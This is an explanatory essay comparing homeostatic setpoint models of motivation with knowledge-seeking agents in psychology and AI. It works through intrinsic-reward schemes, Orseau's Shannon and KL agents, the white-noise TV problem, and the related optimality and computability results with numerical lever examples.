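# Can knowledge-seeking be a distinct goal for artificial agents?

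## What is a setpoint, and what would it mean to want knowledge instead?

In both psychology and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings. Much of what agents do serves to hold some quantity at a certain level, such as body temperature, blood sugar or the charge in a robot's battery. Agents also explore, test and ask questions, apparently to find things out. A knowledge-seeking agent is one whose final goal is to gain knowledge. Neuroscientists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers have all written about such goals, but they do not always mean the same thing by "knowledge".

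A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warm enough. A rat that has gone a day without food looks for some, eats, and stops. A rat that has just eaten its fill still explores a maze when put in one. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) cites this behaviour as evidence that immediate hunger does not explain exploration. It is easy to say what the thermostat's switching brings about, and nearly as easy to say what the hungry rat's search does, but for the fed rat there is no obvious quantity that has fallen too low. One could invent such a quantity, perhaps a "level of maze knowledge", and much of the dispute is about whether doing so explains anything.

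### Setpoints, drives and rewards

A setpoint is a fixed target value for some variable, such as the 20 on a thermostat's dial. When the variable drifts away from the setpoint, the system acts to bring it back. Living bodies have many setpoints, and homeostasis is the process that keeps the body's internal state close to them. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull built a general theory of motivation on this idea, in which a departure from a setpoint creates a drive and animals learn whatever behaviour reduces it.

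A thermostat needs only one response, but a rat has to learn where food is and how to get it. The standard mathematical account of such learning is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, describe the usual components as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a numerical reward for each step. The agent learns a rule for choosing actions that maximizes its expected total reward. Later rewards count for less, because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

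This scheme doesn't specify where the numbers come from. In a video game, the programmer supplies a score, but an animal eating an apple gets only a taste, and its own brain has to work out what that taste is worth. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this difficulty the "reward paradox".

One way out is to compute reward from setpoints, as Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose. They describe the body as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a setpoint h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. Drive is the distance between the present state and the setpoints:

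D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Reward is the drive before an action minus the drive after it, so an action that increases drive produces a negative reward, or punishment. The exponents n and m control how steeply drive grows. Setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. (The paper's text mistakenly gives this as the case m = n = 1, which just adds up the gaps.) The model needs n > m > 1 to match a range of animal data, but the straight-line version is enough to see how it works.

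Suppose an agent has two such quantities, energy and water, each with a setpoint of 10. At (6, 9), it is four units short of energy and one unit short of water, so its drive is √(4² + 1²) = √17, or about 4.12. It eats a meal worth 4 units of energy and moves to (10, 9), which reduces its drive to 1 and gives a reward of about 3.12. A second, identical meal takes energy past its setpoint, to (14, 9), and drive rises back to 4.12. The reward this time is about −3.12, because it depends on the agent's state when it eats as well as on the food.

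Needs also interact. If the agent at (6, 9) drinks one unit of water, its drive falls only from 4.12 to 4, a reward of 0.12. If it drinks the same amount after the first meal, its drive falls from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. Hunger therefore makes water less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin point to this pattern in animals, where hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

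So an agent that plans ahead should eat before it drinks if it discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, eating and then drinking earns 3.12 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.02, while drinking and then eating earns 0.12 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.72. Without discounting, both orders earn 4.12, because the total is just the drop in drive from start to finish. The path makes no difference, even if it passes through a state that would endanger a real animal.

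The theory's central result is that, for any route that starts at drive D₀ and ends at the setpoints, the discounted rewards add up to D₀ − (1 − γ)S, where S is the discounted sum of the drives along the way. The agent cannot change D₀, so it can collect more reward only by making S smaller, which means getting close to the setpoints early and staying there. Maximising reward is therefore equivalent to minimising deviation from the setpoints, and *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses this equivalence as a basis for biologically inspired artificial agents. This also means that maximising something does not in itself distinguish a knowledge-seeking agent from a homeostatic one.

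Foresight can't be the difference either, because an agent that maintains a setpoint can also learn to anticipate disturbances. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, rats received a daily ethanol injection after a distinctive cue, and over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin use this experiment as a test case, and their simulated agent learns the same response because warming up early keeps the later deviation from the setpoint small.

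### How a setpoint shapes behaviour

The target exists before the agent does anything. Evolution set the rat's healthy level of blood sugar, and a person set the thermostat's temperature. The agent has usually been at the target before, as the hungry rat was when it last had a full stomach. Reaching the target ends the behaviour, because at (10, 10) any further meal or drink brings a punishment. The body then burns energy and loses water, so its state drifts away from the target and the behaviour starts again.

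An agent of this kind has little reason to go anywhere new. Keramati and Gutkin simulated one with a single internal quantity, a setpoint of 0 and a starting value of 30. It could move one unit up or down at each step and began without knowing which was better. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. Stepping outwards brought a punishment, so the agent was less likely to do it again when it returned to the same place. This is an excellent property for an animal, which would die if its body temperature went past 45°C. But the agent never finds out what lies beyond its boundary, and its reward gives it no reason to unless the discovery would bring it nearer to 0.

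The fed rat only partly fits the pattern. It has no stored value for what it will know after exploring the maze. Using what it has learned does not use up the knowledge the way running uses up energy, although memories fade and mazes change. But if the rat loses interest once it has learned the layout, satisfaction has stopped its exploring much as satisfaction stops eating.

Previous acquaintance with the target is probably the least essential feature. Juechems and Summerfield extend the model from bodily needs to "cognitive setpoints", such as financial stability or professional status, and they measure the value of an action by how much closer it brings the agent to them. In their example, a schoolgirl decides to become a lawyer. She has never been one, but she can tell roughly how far away she is, and that distance guides her choice of law school, her studying for exams and her evenings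 with friends. They also cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to work until they have earned a fixed sum and then go home, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. The schoolgirl and the drivers, like the thermostat, have a target that can be described before it is reached. Someone who wants to know who broke the window can describe her target only up to a point. She can say that she wants to have the answer, but she can't include the culprit's name, because then she would have nothing left to find out.

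*Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (Kelkar, 2021) stretches the notion much further. It proposes that everything in cognition that can feel good or bad is homeostasis, including emotions, habits, career goals, raising a hand, and even completing a thought. Each has a variable with a target state. Kelkar uses "homeostasis" in a broad sense that allows targets to move, and he traces this sense to the physiologist Walter Cannon. In a fever, for example, chemical signals raise the brain's target for body temperature, and the body heats itself to meet it. In this broad sense, the fed rat is a homeostatic agent almost by definition. But if every goal counts as a regulated variable, calling curiosity homeostatic no longer tells us whether it works as hunger does. Kelkar lists how curiosity would emerge as an open question.

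Mathematics also makes relabelling easy, but the new label may hold only under particular conditions, as the eating model shows. To represent very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T, unrelated to need, to the reward for a meal. When drive is the squared distance from a single setpoint, the bonus changes the reward exactly as raising the setpoint by T/(2K) would, where K is the size of the meal. With a setpoint of 10, meals worth 4 and a bonus of 8, the agent behaves as though its setpoint were 11. An observer who saw only meals of that size could say that the agent eats for pleasure or that it regulates to a higher level, and both descriptions would fit its behaviour equally well. If the meals were cut to 2 units, however, the apparent setpoint would move to 12, whereas a real setpoint would not change with the size of the meal. A redescription in terms of setpoints is therefore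 more than a choice of words only if it still holds when circumstances change.

Keramati and Gutkin write that their model applies only to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them. They list "novelty-induced reward" among those it does not yet cover, so they do not claim that it explains curiosity. Juechems and Summerfield also limit their proposal, accepting that liking alone drives some behaviour, whatever the state of the setpoints. Hull's theory lost support partly because animals keep eating after food has been put directly into their stomachs, and because hungry animals will drink saccharine water, which has no nutritional value.

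### Knowledge, belief and information

Philosophers call knowledge factive because an agent can know something only if it is true, whereas it can believe something false. A rat that expects food at the end of the left-hand passage may know that the food is there, but if somebody has moved the food, the rat only believes it. A lucky guess does not count as knowledge either. In Nagel's account of learning agents, a representation is knowledge when its truth explains why the agent still has it, since trial and error would have removed it had it been false.

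The difference between belief and knowledge matters once either becomes a goal. An agent that only wanted to hold *some* belief about who broke the window could satisfy itself by picking a name. Nagel presses this point against the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who in one passage describes the reward of curiosity as acquiring a belief that answers the question. A false belief can also answer the question, and an animal that becomes decisive without becoming accurate may be worse off than before. Carruthers could reply, as Nagel allows, that natural selection has made looking, sniffing and handling lead mostly to true beliefs, so an animal that wants belief will usually get knowledge. That seems right for animals in the surroundings that shaped their methods. But the connection with truth then depends on the methods, so an agent with the same goal and worse methods would be just as satisfied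 with a false belief.

Information, in the technical sense that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how unpredictable a signal is, whether or not anybody can learn from it. Nagel borrows an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a television showing random white noise. If the screen has 100 by 100 pixels and each is black or white with equal chance, every frame carries 10,000 bits, the most such a screen can carry. Somebody could watch it for a year and still predict the next frame no better than at the start. A permanently dark room provides almost no information, and a visitor learns its one regularity at once. A drive for raw information would keep an agent in front of the television forever. Curious creatures tire of both the television and the dark room, presumably because neither offers anything further to learn.

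Psychologists often write that curiosity seeks "information" when they mean something closer to knowledge. Measures of learning can reflect this difference. Information gain, for instance, measures how much an observation changes the learner's probabilities over its hypotheses. It falls to zero on white noise once the learner has concluded that the signal is only noise.

### Three senses of "distinct"

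Calling knowledge-seeking a distinct goal can mean that it differs in form from keeping a setpoint, that agents pursue knowledge for its own sake, or that it requires a special sort of representation in the agent. These claims are largely independent. Thirst has the form of a setpoint, yet a thirsty animal wants water for no further reason of its own. Knowledge-seeking could differ in form from thirst even if every agent valued knowledge only as a means to something else.

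**Does knowledge-seeking have a different form from keeping a setpoint?** A defender of the homeostatic view can treat ignorance as a distance and complete knowledge as the setpoint, so that each passage the rat explores reduces its drive. An opponent will ask how the agent measures its distance from an answer it does not have, and what corresponds to depletion once it has learned everything about the maze. The portion-size case suggests that useful evidence would come from situations where a fixed target and an open-ended appetite for learning would lead to different behaviour.

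**Is knowledge pursued for itself or for other ends?** An agent's goal is final if the agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it as a means to something else. A hungry rat that checks which passage holds food wants to know where the food is only because it wants to eat. An agent can also learn without any desire to learn. AlphaZero, a program whose reward depended only on winning or losing games, learned to play chess at a superhuman level, and Nagel describes it as knowing a great deal about chess but having no curiosity.

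Moerland and colleagues make a related division between kinds of reward. Extrinsic reward depends on what the agent finds in the world. A reward for food, for example, never occurs in a world without food. Intrinsic reward, such as curiosity, depends on the agent's own history and its current model of its surroundings, and it can arise anywhere. This division differs from the earlier one because "for what purpose?" can have one answer for the agent and another for whatever made the agent. An engineer may add an intrinsic reward for learning solely because it raises the agent's game score. Learning is then a means for the engineer, but it needs no further justification within the agent's own reward. Natural selection relates to animals in much the same way. On Nagel's view, curiosity spread because knowledge helps animals survive, but a curious animal wants knowledge, not survival. Showing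 that curiosity is useful therefore does not show that it is instrumental for the creature that has it.

**Must the agent represent knowledge, or its unknown target, to aim at it?** In 2018 Carruthers argued that the agent need not represent knowledge. Fear makes an animal run, and running usually brings safety, even though the animal has no concept of safety. Likewise, curiosity could make a creature with no concept of knowledge look and sniff, which usually brings knowledge. He has since moved partly towards the opposite view, and now holds that signals with the content *not known* and *learning is happening* sustain an animal's curiosity.

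Nagel bases her own position on an analogy with thirst. Thirst functions to keep the whole body's fluids in balance, but neurons in the forebrain respond to the concentration of ions, which is only a proxy for that balance. She argues that surprise is the proxy for gaining knowledge. Even an animal that cannot think about its own mind can be surprised, and when creatures that learn from their mistakes are surprised, they are generally learning something.

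A proxy can be present without the thing it stands for. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its drive. They attribute the appeal of saccharin to its taste, which leads the animal to overestimate this reduction. Similarly, an illusion can surprise an animal and leave it with a false belief. Whether an agent guided by surprise is aiming at knowledge or only at surprise depends on whether its aim is fixed by the signal it responds to or by the function that signal serves. Nagel can appeal to what natural selection favoured to settle an animal's aim. The corresponding appeal for an artificial agent would be to what its designers intended, but it is much less clear that their intentions settle the agent's own aim.

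## How does an agent that seeks knowledge work?

An engineer can't simply reward a machine for being right about its surroundings, because checking would require the answers the machine has yet to find. They have to compute the reward from something the machine already has, such as a count of the places it has visited or a record of its mistakes. Researchers have mostly used novelty, prediction error, learning progress and information gain. Like surprise in Nagel's account of animals, each is a proxy for gaining knowledge and can be present without it.

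The differences are easy to calculate in an example with three levers, where every pull shows either a 0 or a 1. Lever A works like a fair coin, and the agent knows this. Lever B shows the same digit every time, but the agent doesn't know which digit and thinks both equally likely. Lever C works like a biased coin that shows 1 either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the agent again thinks both equally likely. The agent learns nothing from pulling A, learns B's digit in one pull, and needs several pulls to learn C's bias.

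### Four rewards for learning

The simplest scheme rewards novelty. The agent keeps a count N(s) of its visits to each state s, and each visit earns

r = β / √N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first pull of a lever earns 1, the second 0.71 and the fourth 0.5. These figures are the same for all three levers, since a count registers only that the agent has been somewhere, whether or not it found anything out. An agent with no other reward would go on pulling each lever in turn. Counting also breaks down when states rarely repeat. A robot's camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice, so nearly every image has a count of one and the bonus never falls. Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, worked around this in video games by training a model of how probable each screen was. They derived a "pseudo-count"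 from the amount by which one more viewing raised that probability, so a new screen that resembled familiar ones counted as partly visited.

Prediction error is the gap between what the agent expected and what it observed. If the agent gives a probability p to seeing a 1 and then sees the digit x, a common choice of reward is

r = (x − p)²

Lever B gives a reward of 0.25 on the first pull and nothing afterwards, as it should. But lever A gives 0.25 on every pull, because no amount of experience improves on a guess of one half. Lever C also starts at 0.25 and then settles at an average of 0.09, since even an agent that knows the bias can't predict every result. An agent with this reward therefore ends up pulling lever A, the only one it can't learn anything from.

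Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s that the reward should track improvement in the agent's predictions. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later built robots on this principle, which they called learning progress. The agent records its errors in each kind of activity and compares an earlier stretch with a recent one:

r = average earlier error − average recent error

Lever A now earns nothing, because its error stays at 0.25. B earns 0.25 once, and C earns 0.16 in total as its error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The weakness of learning progress is that the agent has to make progress before it can detect any. A person learning to read an unfamiliar script may go weeks without measurable improvement, and an agent in that position would earn nothing and switch to another task. Forgetting is also a problem, because an agent that forgets a skill can earn the reward again by relearning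 it.

Schmidhuber's later version, compression progress, measures improvement by how briefly the agent can write down everything it has seen. The reward is the number of bits that a new model of the world saves over the old one on the same history. Suppose an agent has pulled B ten times and seen ten 1s, but has been treating B as a fair coin, so its record takes 10 bits. Once it notices that the digit never changes, it needs only 1 bit to specify the digit, plus the bits needed to describe the rule. Ten pulls of A take 10 bits even under the best model, so the agent can make no such discovery there.

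If the agent holds explicit probabilities over its hypotheses, the engineer can reward the change that an observation makes to them. The agent's uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, H(w) = −Σ w log₂ w. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The information gain is

r = H(w before) − H(w after)

Before it pulls a lever, the agent doesn't know what it will see, so it chooses by expected gain, the average gain over the possible results, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Pulling A has an expected gain of 0 because the agent has nothing to learn about A. The first pull of B removes the agent's one bit of uncertainty about B, so later pulls remove none.

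Suppose the first pull of lever C shows a 1. This result had a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis that C favours 1s and 0.1 under the rival hypothesis, so the agent's probabilities for the two move from one half each to 0.9 and 0.1. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, a gain of 0.531. A 0 would have produced the same gain, so 0.531 is also the expected gain. On the second pull, the agent expects another 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second 1 would raise the probability of the leading hypothesis to about 0.988 and reduce entropy by a further 0.374 bits. A 0 would cancel the first result and return entropy to 1 bit, a loss of 0.531. The expected gain from the second pull is therefore 0.82 × 0.374 − 0.18 × 0.531 = 0.211. The third pull adds 0.120 on average, and the expected total can never exceed the agent's initial 1 bit of uncertainty.

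The reward has fallen between one pull and the next because the agent knows more, though the lever and the act of pulling it are the same. The value of a pull therefore can't be worked out from the machine alone. An agent that had already watched somebody else pull B would get no reward for pulling it.

That loss of 0.531 bits may look odd as a payment for evidence. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) define information gain by a slightly different measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which says how far the new probabilities lie from the old ones:

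KL(after ‖ before) = Σ w_after log₂ (w_after / w_before)

The divergence is never negative. On the second pull of C, the agent earns 0.096 bits for a confirming 1 and 0.737 for a contradicting 0. The average is again 0.211, so agents with the two rewards make the same choices, but the divergence reward is larger when the agent changes its mind, while the other is larger when it becomes surer. If C really does favour 1s, the stray 0 moves the agent away from the truth yet earns it the larger divergence reward. By the agent's own estimate, information gain leads towards knowledge on average, but any single gain may lead away from it.

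### Orseau's agents

An agent in a real environment isn't given two hypotheses per lever. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed a knowledge-seeking agent that starts with almost no assumptions. He based it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent that seeks reward. AIXI's hypothesis space contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. The prior probability of an environment ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, its prior probability is about a thousandth as large.

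Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the machinery in compact form. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted average of what all its hypotheses predict,

ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to the observation e. When e arrives, the agent multiplies each weight w_ν by ν(e)/ξ(e), which raises the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the rest. To choose an action, the agent works through everything it could do, everything it might then observe, everything it could do next, and so on up to some horizon. It takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total. Planning of this kind will take an agent down a long empty corridor, where it learns nothing, if it expects to find untried levers at the other end.

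A knowledge-seeking agent works in the same way, except that it adds up a different quantity. Ring and Orseau gave an early version for worlds without chance in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Each hypothesis is a program that would output one series of observations, so every observation eliminates the programs that would have output something else. The agent's utility is minus the total prior weight of the programs that remain at some fixed distance in the future, so it acts to eliminate as much of that weight as it can by then. Ring and Orseau argue that, of the four kinds of agent they compare, only this one would not constantly use a device for faking its own observations. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau presented the agent as fully autonomous because it needs no teacher to give it rewards. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial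 General Intelligence*, that such an agent avoids the usual choice between exploiting what it knows and exploring for something better, because for it "exploration is exploitation".

Two versions of the knowledge-seeking agent have become standard. The Shannon agent, or entropy-seeking agent, receives a reward of −log₂ ξ(e) for each observation, so the reward is larger when the agent assigned the observation a lower probability. Its expected reward is the entropy of its own predictions. The KL agent, or information-seeking agent, is rewarded for information gain. Work by Storck and colleagues in 1995 was a forerunner of the KL agent, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* lists the two together.

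Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, shows how the two are related. An agent can be unsure what it will see because it is unsure which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis itself involves chance. The entropy of its predictions contains both kinds of uncertainty, while expected information gain contains only the first. For lever C, the full bit of entropy on the first pull consists of 0.531 bits about which way the coin leans and 0.469 bits of chance that would remain even if the agent knew. The levers give these values, in bits:

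| Lever | Entropy, first pull | Expected gain, first pull | Entropy, second pull | Expected gain, second pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: known fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: always 0 or always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: bias 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.680 | 0.211 |

The KL agent pulls B once and then works on C, and it never has a reason to touch A. The Shannon agent is indifferent among the three levers at first, but once it has pulled B and C, it prefers A from then on. In a world without chance, the two agents would behave alike, because all their uncertainty would be about which hypothesis is true.

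### The white-noise television

Schmidhuber's detuned television is an extreme case of this problem. To the Shannon agent, each 10,000-bit frame is worth as much as ten thousand first pulls of lever B, however many frames it has already watched. Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Rewarding novelty or prediction error has the same result, since every frame is new and nobody can predict the next one.

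The KL agent watches a screen of random noise for a while and then leaves. It soon assigns nearly all its probability to hypotheses in which each pixel is a coin toss. Those hypotheses make the same predictions, so no frame can be evidence for one over another, and the expected information gain falls towards zero. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that this agent does not treat noise as information.

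Changing the reward would not have been enough on its own. Ring and Orseau's hypotheses were all deterministic programs, and an agent limited to those learns something from every random frame, because the frame rules out all the programs that would have produced a different one. Infinitely many programs remain, so the next random frame is informative too. The agent can lose interest in noise only if its hypotheses allow for the possibility that the frames are random, so the 2013 hypothesis space includes environments that involve chance.

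Aslanides built small versions of these agents and ran them in simulated grids of rooms and walls. When the grid contained a source of noise, the entropy-seeking agents stayed with it and stopped exploring, while the KL agent explored normally. In another run, the KL agent was still exploring at step 200, long after it had visited every tile it could reach, because any tile might hide a dispenser that gave a reward only some of the time, and one visit could not rule that out.

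Programs that learn from camera images or game screens use neural networks, which don't keep a list of hypotheses with a probability for each, so their designers have had to look for remedies that take less computation. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but computed it on a filtered version of the scene. They trained a network to work out which action the agent had taken between two successive images. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help with that task, so the network tends to leave them out of its summary of the scene, and the agent then earns no reward for failing to predict them. The agent still explored well when white noise covered 40% of its view.

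The filter works only while the noise is unrelated to the agent's actions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent a remote control that switched to a random channel. The agent could then cause the unpredictable pictures, and its progress through the maze slowed drastically.

Using several networks instead of one gives a closer approximation to information gain. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta (2019) trained a group of networks on the same data and rewarded the agent for going where their predictions differed. The networks disagree in unfamiliar territory because each generalizes differently from the data. In front of white noise, they all eventually predict the same average grey, so the reward disappears even though their predictions are still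 wrong. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Ramanan Sekar and colleagues (2020) let the agent simulate possible futures and head for those where it expected disagreement. Earlier curious agents mostly had to find something surprising by chance before they could be rewarded for it. Disagreement is still only an estimate of information gain, since the networks can agree on something false and may take a long time to agree about noise.

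Much of this work used Atari games, above all *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. With Bellemare's pseudo-counts, an agent reached far more of the game's rooms than agents using ordinary methods had. *Agent57* (2020), by Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, combined novelty bonuses with other techniques and beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual collection. Similar bonuses have since been used to train language models. *CDE* (2025), by Runpeng Dai and colleagues, rewarded a model for correct answers and added two bonuses, one for answers to which the model assigned low probability and one where several estimates of its likely success disagreed. Each of these systems combines a reward for learning with a reward for succeeding at something else, so they are poor examples of an agent that seeks only knowledge.

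### What the theorems establish

Orseau proved that his 2011 agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which set how much each future step counts. This means that the value of the agent's behavior, measured in the agent's own terms, converges to the best achievable value. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports the same result for both the Shannon agent and the KL agent in all deterministic computable environments. Aslanides writes in a summary that the result also holds for the KL agent in noisy environments.

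Another theorem, which bears more directly on knowledge, shows that the KL agent learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. AIXI learns how much reward its own habits bring, but may never learn about anything else. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that AIXI will follow almost any routine that earns a reasonable reward if its prior puts most of its weight on worlds where any departure from the routine leads to zero reward forever. While AIXI follows the routine, those worlds look exactly like ordinary ones, so it never gets evidence against the prior. A passive observer would eventually overcome a bad prior, but AIXI would have to depart from the routine to collect the evidence, and the risk of losing all future reward looks too great.

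Hybrid agents fix this by seeking knowledge some of the time. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp computes the expected information gain at every step. If the gain exceeds a threshold, the agent behaves as a KL agent for a while, and otherwise it pursues reward. The threshold shrinks towards zero, so the agent never stops exploring for good, but the fraction of time it spends exploring also shrinks towards zero. Its average shortfall from the best possible reward then vanishes. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes a later agent that is less likely to start an exploratory "expedition" when the expected information gain is lower. Both agents seek knowledge only as a means to reward.

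Results about the limit of infinite time are fairly weak guarantees, because they don't limit how long the agent will take. Aslanides also points out that once an agent has fallen into a state it cannot leave, all policies are equally good, so a trapped agent counts as optimal. The KL agent does have an advantage here. Orseau and colleagues show that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since it could learn nothing more there. Orseau contrasts this with an agent whose goal is to predict its future correctly. That agent might benefit from entering a trap where every action produces the same observation, since its predictions would then be perfect.

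The KL agent generally does not reach certainty either. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute it, and there is a similar hypothesis for every later date. The agent's entropy would be zero if it had ruled out every hypothesis except the true one, but it may never do so in a hypothesis space this broad.

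None of these agents could run on a real computer. Even K(ν) can't be computed, because no program can find the length of the shortest program in every case. For Shannon and KL agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that policies within any chosen margin of the best are limit computable. This means that a program can print a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, though it may never be able to tell how close it has come. Their bound for exactly optimal policies is one level higher, where a program would also need to be given answers that no ordinary program can work out, such as whether another program ever stops. They leave open whether that bound can be lowered, but expect that it cannot. AIXI also has limit-computable policies within any margin of the best, so seeking knowledge is not obviously harder to compute than seeking reward.

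They also found a problem with how the Shannon agent calculates entropy. Some programs stop producing output partway, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. In their example, an agent has to find out which of two worlds it is in. One action would reveal the answer, but in either world it produces an observation only 10% of the time. The other action produces a 0 half the time in both worlds and reveals nothing. The entropy formula gives 0.432 bits for the useful action and 0.5 for the useless one, so the agent chooses the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 changes the values to 1 bit and 0, and the agent chooses correctly.

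An agent that runs on a real computer has to use a much smaller hypothesis space, and the guarantees assume that this space contains the truth. Suppose that lever C alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 instead of behaving like a biased coin, but the agent still has only its two hypotheses. Each 1 moves its probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and each 0 moves them back to one half. Its expected gain therefore alternates between 0.531 and 0.211 for as long as it keeps pulling. The KL agent is immune to white noise, but it can keep pulling this perfectly regular lever indefinitely because it always expects to learn something from the next pull.

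## Can the wish to know be rewritten as keeping a setpoint?

The expected information gain from pulling lever C falls from 0.531 bits to 0.211 and then to 0.120 as the agent learns, much as a rat finds food less rewarding as it fills up. If the agent has a fixed, finite list of hypotheses, the resemblance is exact, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Ignorance as a drive

Let the agent's drive be the entropy of its probabilities, H(w), and let the setpoint be zero. The homeostatic reward for an observation is then the fall in entropy, which is already one of the two measures of information gain. The other, the KL divergence, takes one more step. Writing w for the old probabilities and w′ for the new ones,

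KL(w′ ‖ w) = −H(w′) − Σ w′ log₂ w

An observation can move the agent's probabilities up or down, but by the agent's own estimate the new ones must average out to the old ones. If it expected to become more confident of a hypothesis on average, it ought to be more confident already. Averaging over everything it might observe therefore turns −Σ w′ log₂ w into −Σ w log₂ w, which is H(w):

expected KL = H(w) − expected H(w′)

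So the KL agent, which maximizes expected information gain, always chooses the plan that it expects to reduce its drive the most.

The total reward is also limited. The entropy after one observation is the entropy before the next, so the intermediate terms cancel, and the lifetime total is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy at the end. With the three levers, the agent starts with no uncertainty about A, 1 bit about B and 1 bit about C, so it can earn at most 2 bits. A learner with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses can earn up to about 10 bits. Keramati and Gutkin's result about discounting also applies here. With γ = 0.9, pulling B and then C is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.531 = 1.48 bits on average, and the reverse order is worth 0.531 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.43, so the agent should pull B first for the same reason that the hungry agent should eat before it drinks.

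The two measures agree only in expectation. Suppose lever C shows a 1 and then a 0, which returns the agent to even odds. The net fall in entropy over the two pulls is zero, but the divergences add up to 0.531 + 0.737 = 1.268 bits, more than the agent's initial uncertainty about C. The limit therefore holds for every history if the reward is the fall in entropy, but only on average if it is the divergence.

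This version of the homeostatic view can also explain how an agent estimates its distance from an answer it does not have. If the true hypothesis has probability w, the agent is −log₂ w bits short of certainty about it. The agent can't calculate this figure, because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it can calculate the probability-weighted average over all the hypotheses, which is the entropy of its beliefs. After lever C has shown a single 1, the agent is 0.15 bits from the truth if C favours 1s and 3.32 bits from it otherwise. The probabilities of these two cases are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.469 bits. Unlike Juechems and Summerfield's schoolgirl, who knows roughly how far she is from being a lawyer and in which direction to go, the agent can estimate the distance but doesn't know the direction.

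### What the rewriting leaves out

An agent that is learning about lever B can reach zero entropy by becoming certain that the digit is 0 or that it is 1. Either certainty meets the setpoint, and the lever determines which one the agent reaches. False certainty also meets it. If a fault made the agent certain of the wrong digit before it had pulled anything, its entropy would be zero and it would have no reason to check. This misinformed agent would have reached its target, whereas a thermostat with a broken thermometer has missed its target because the room really is too cold. The agent's reward normally leads to knowledge because the agent revises its probabilities correctly when it gets evidence, but the rule for revising them is not part of the drive.

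A defender could build truth into the setpoint by using the real distance, −log₂ of the probability the agent assigns to the true hypothesis, as the drive. Certainty about the wrong digit would then be the worst state, with an infinite drive. But nobody can calculate that drive without already knowing the answer. The defender has to choose between a drive toward certainty, which the agent can measure, and a drive toward knowledge, which it can't.

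The second omission is depletion. Once an agent has pulled B, it knows the digit, and its drive rises again only if it forgets or the world changes. Suppose B's digit has a 10% chance of flipping between pulls. An agent that has just seen a 1 is then only 90% sure what the next pull will show, so its drive rises to 0.469 bits and it has a reason to look again. Seeking knowledge then resembles hunger, but drive reduction and information gain are now different rewards. In the homeostatic model, each rise in drive is subtracted from the agent's reward, so its total stays within the original limit. An agent rewarded only for what it learns earns reward each time it relearns the digit and loses none as its knowledge goes out of date, so its total can grow without limit.

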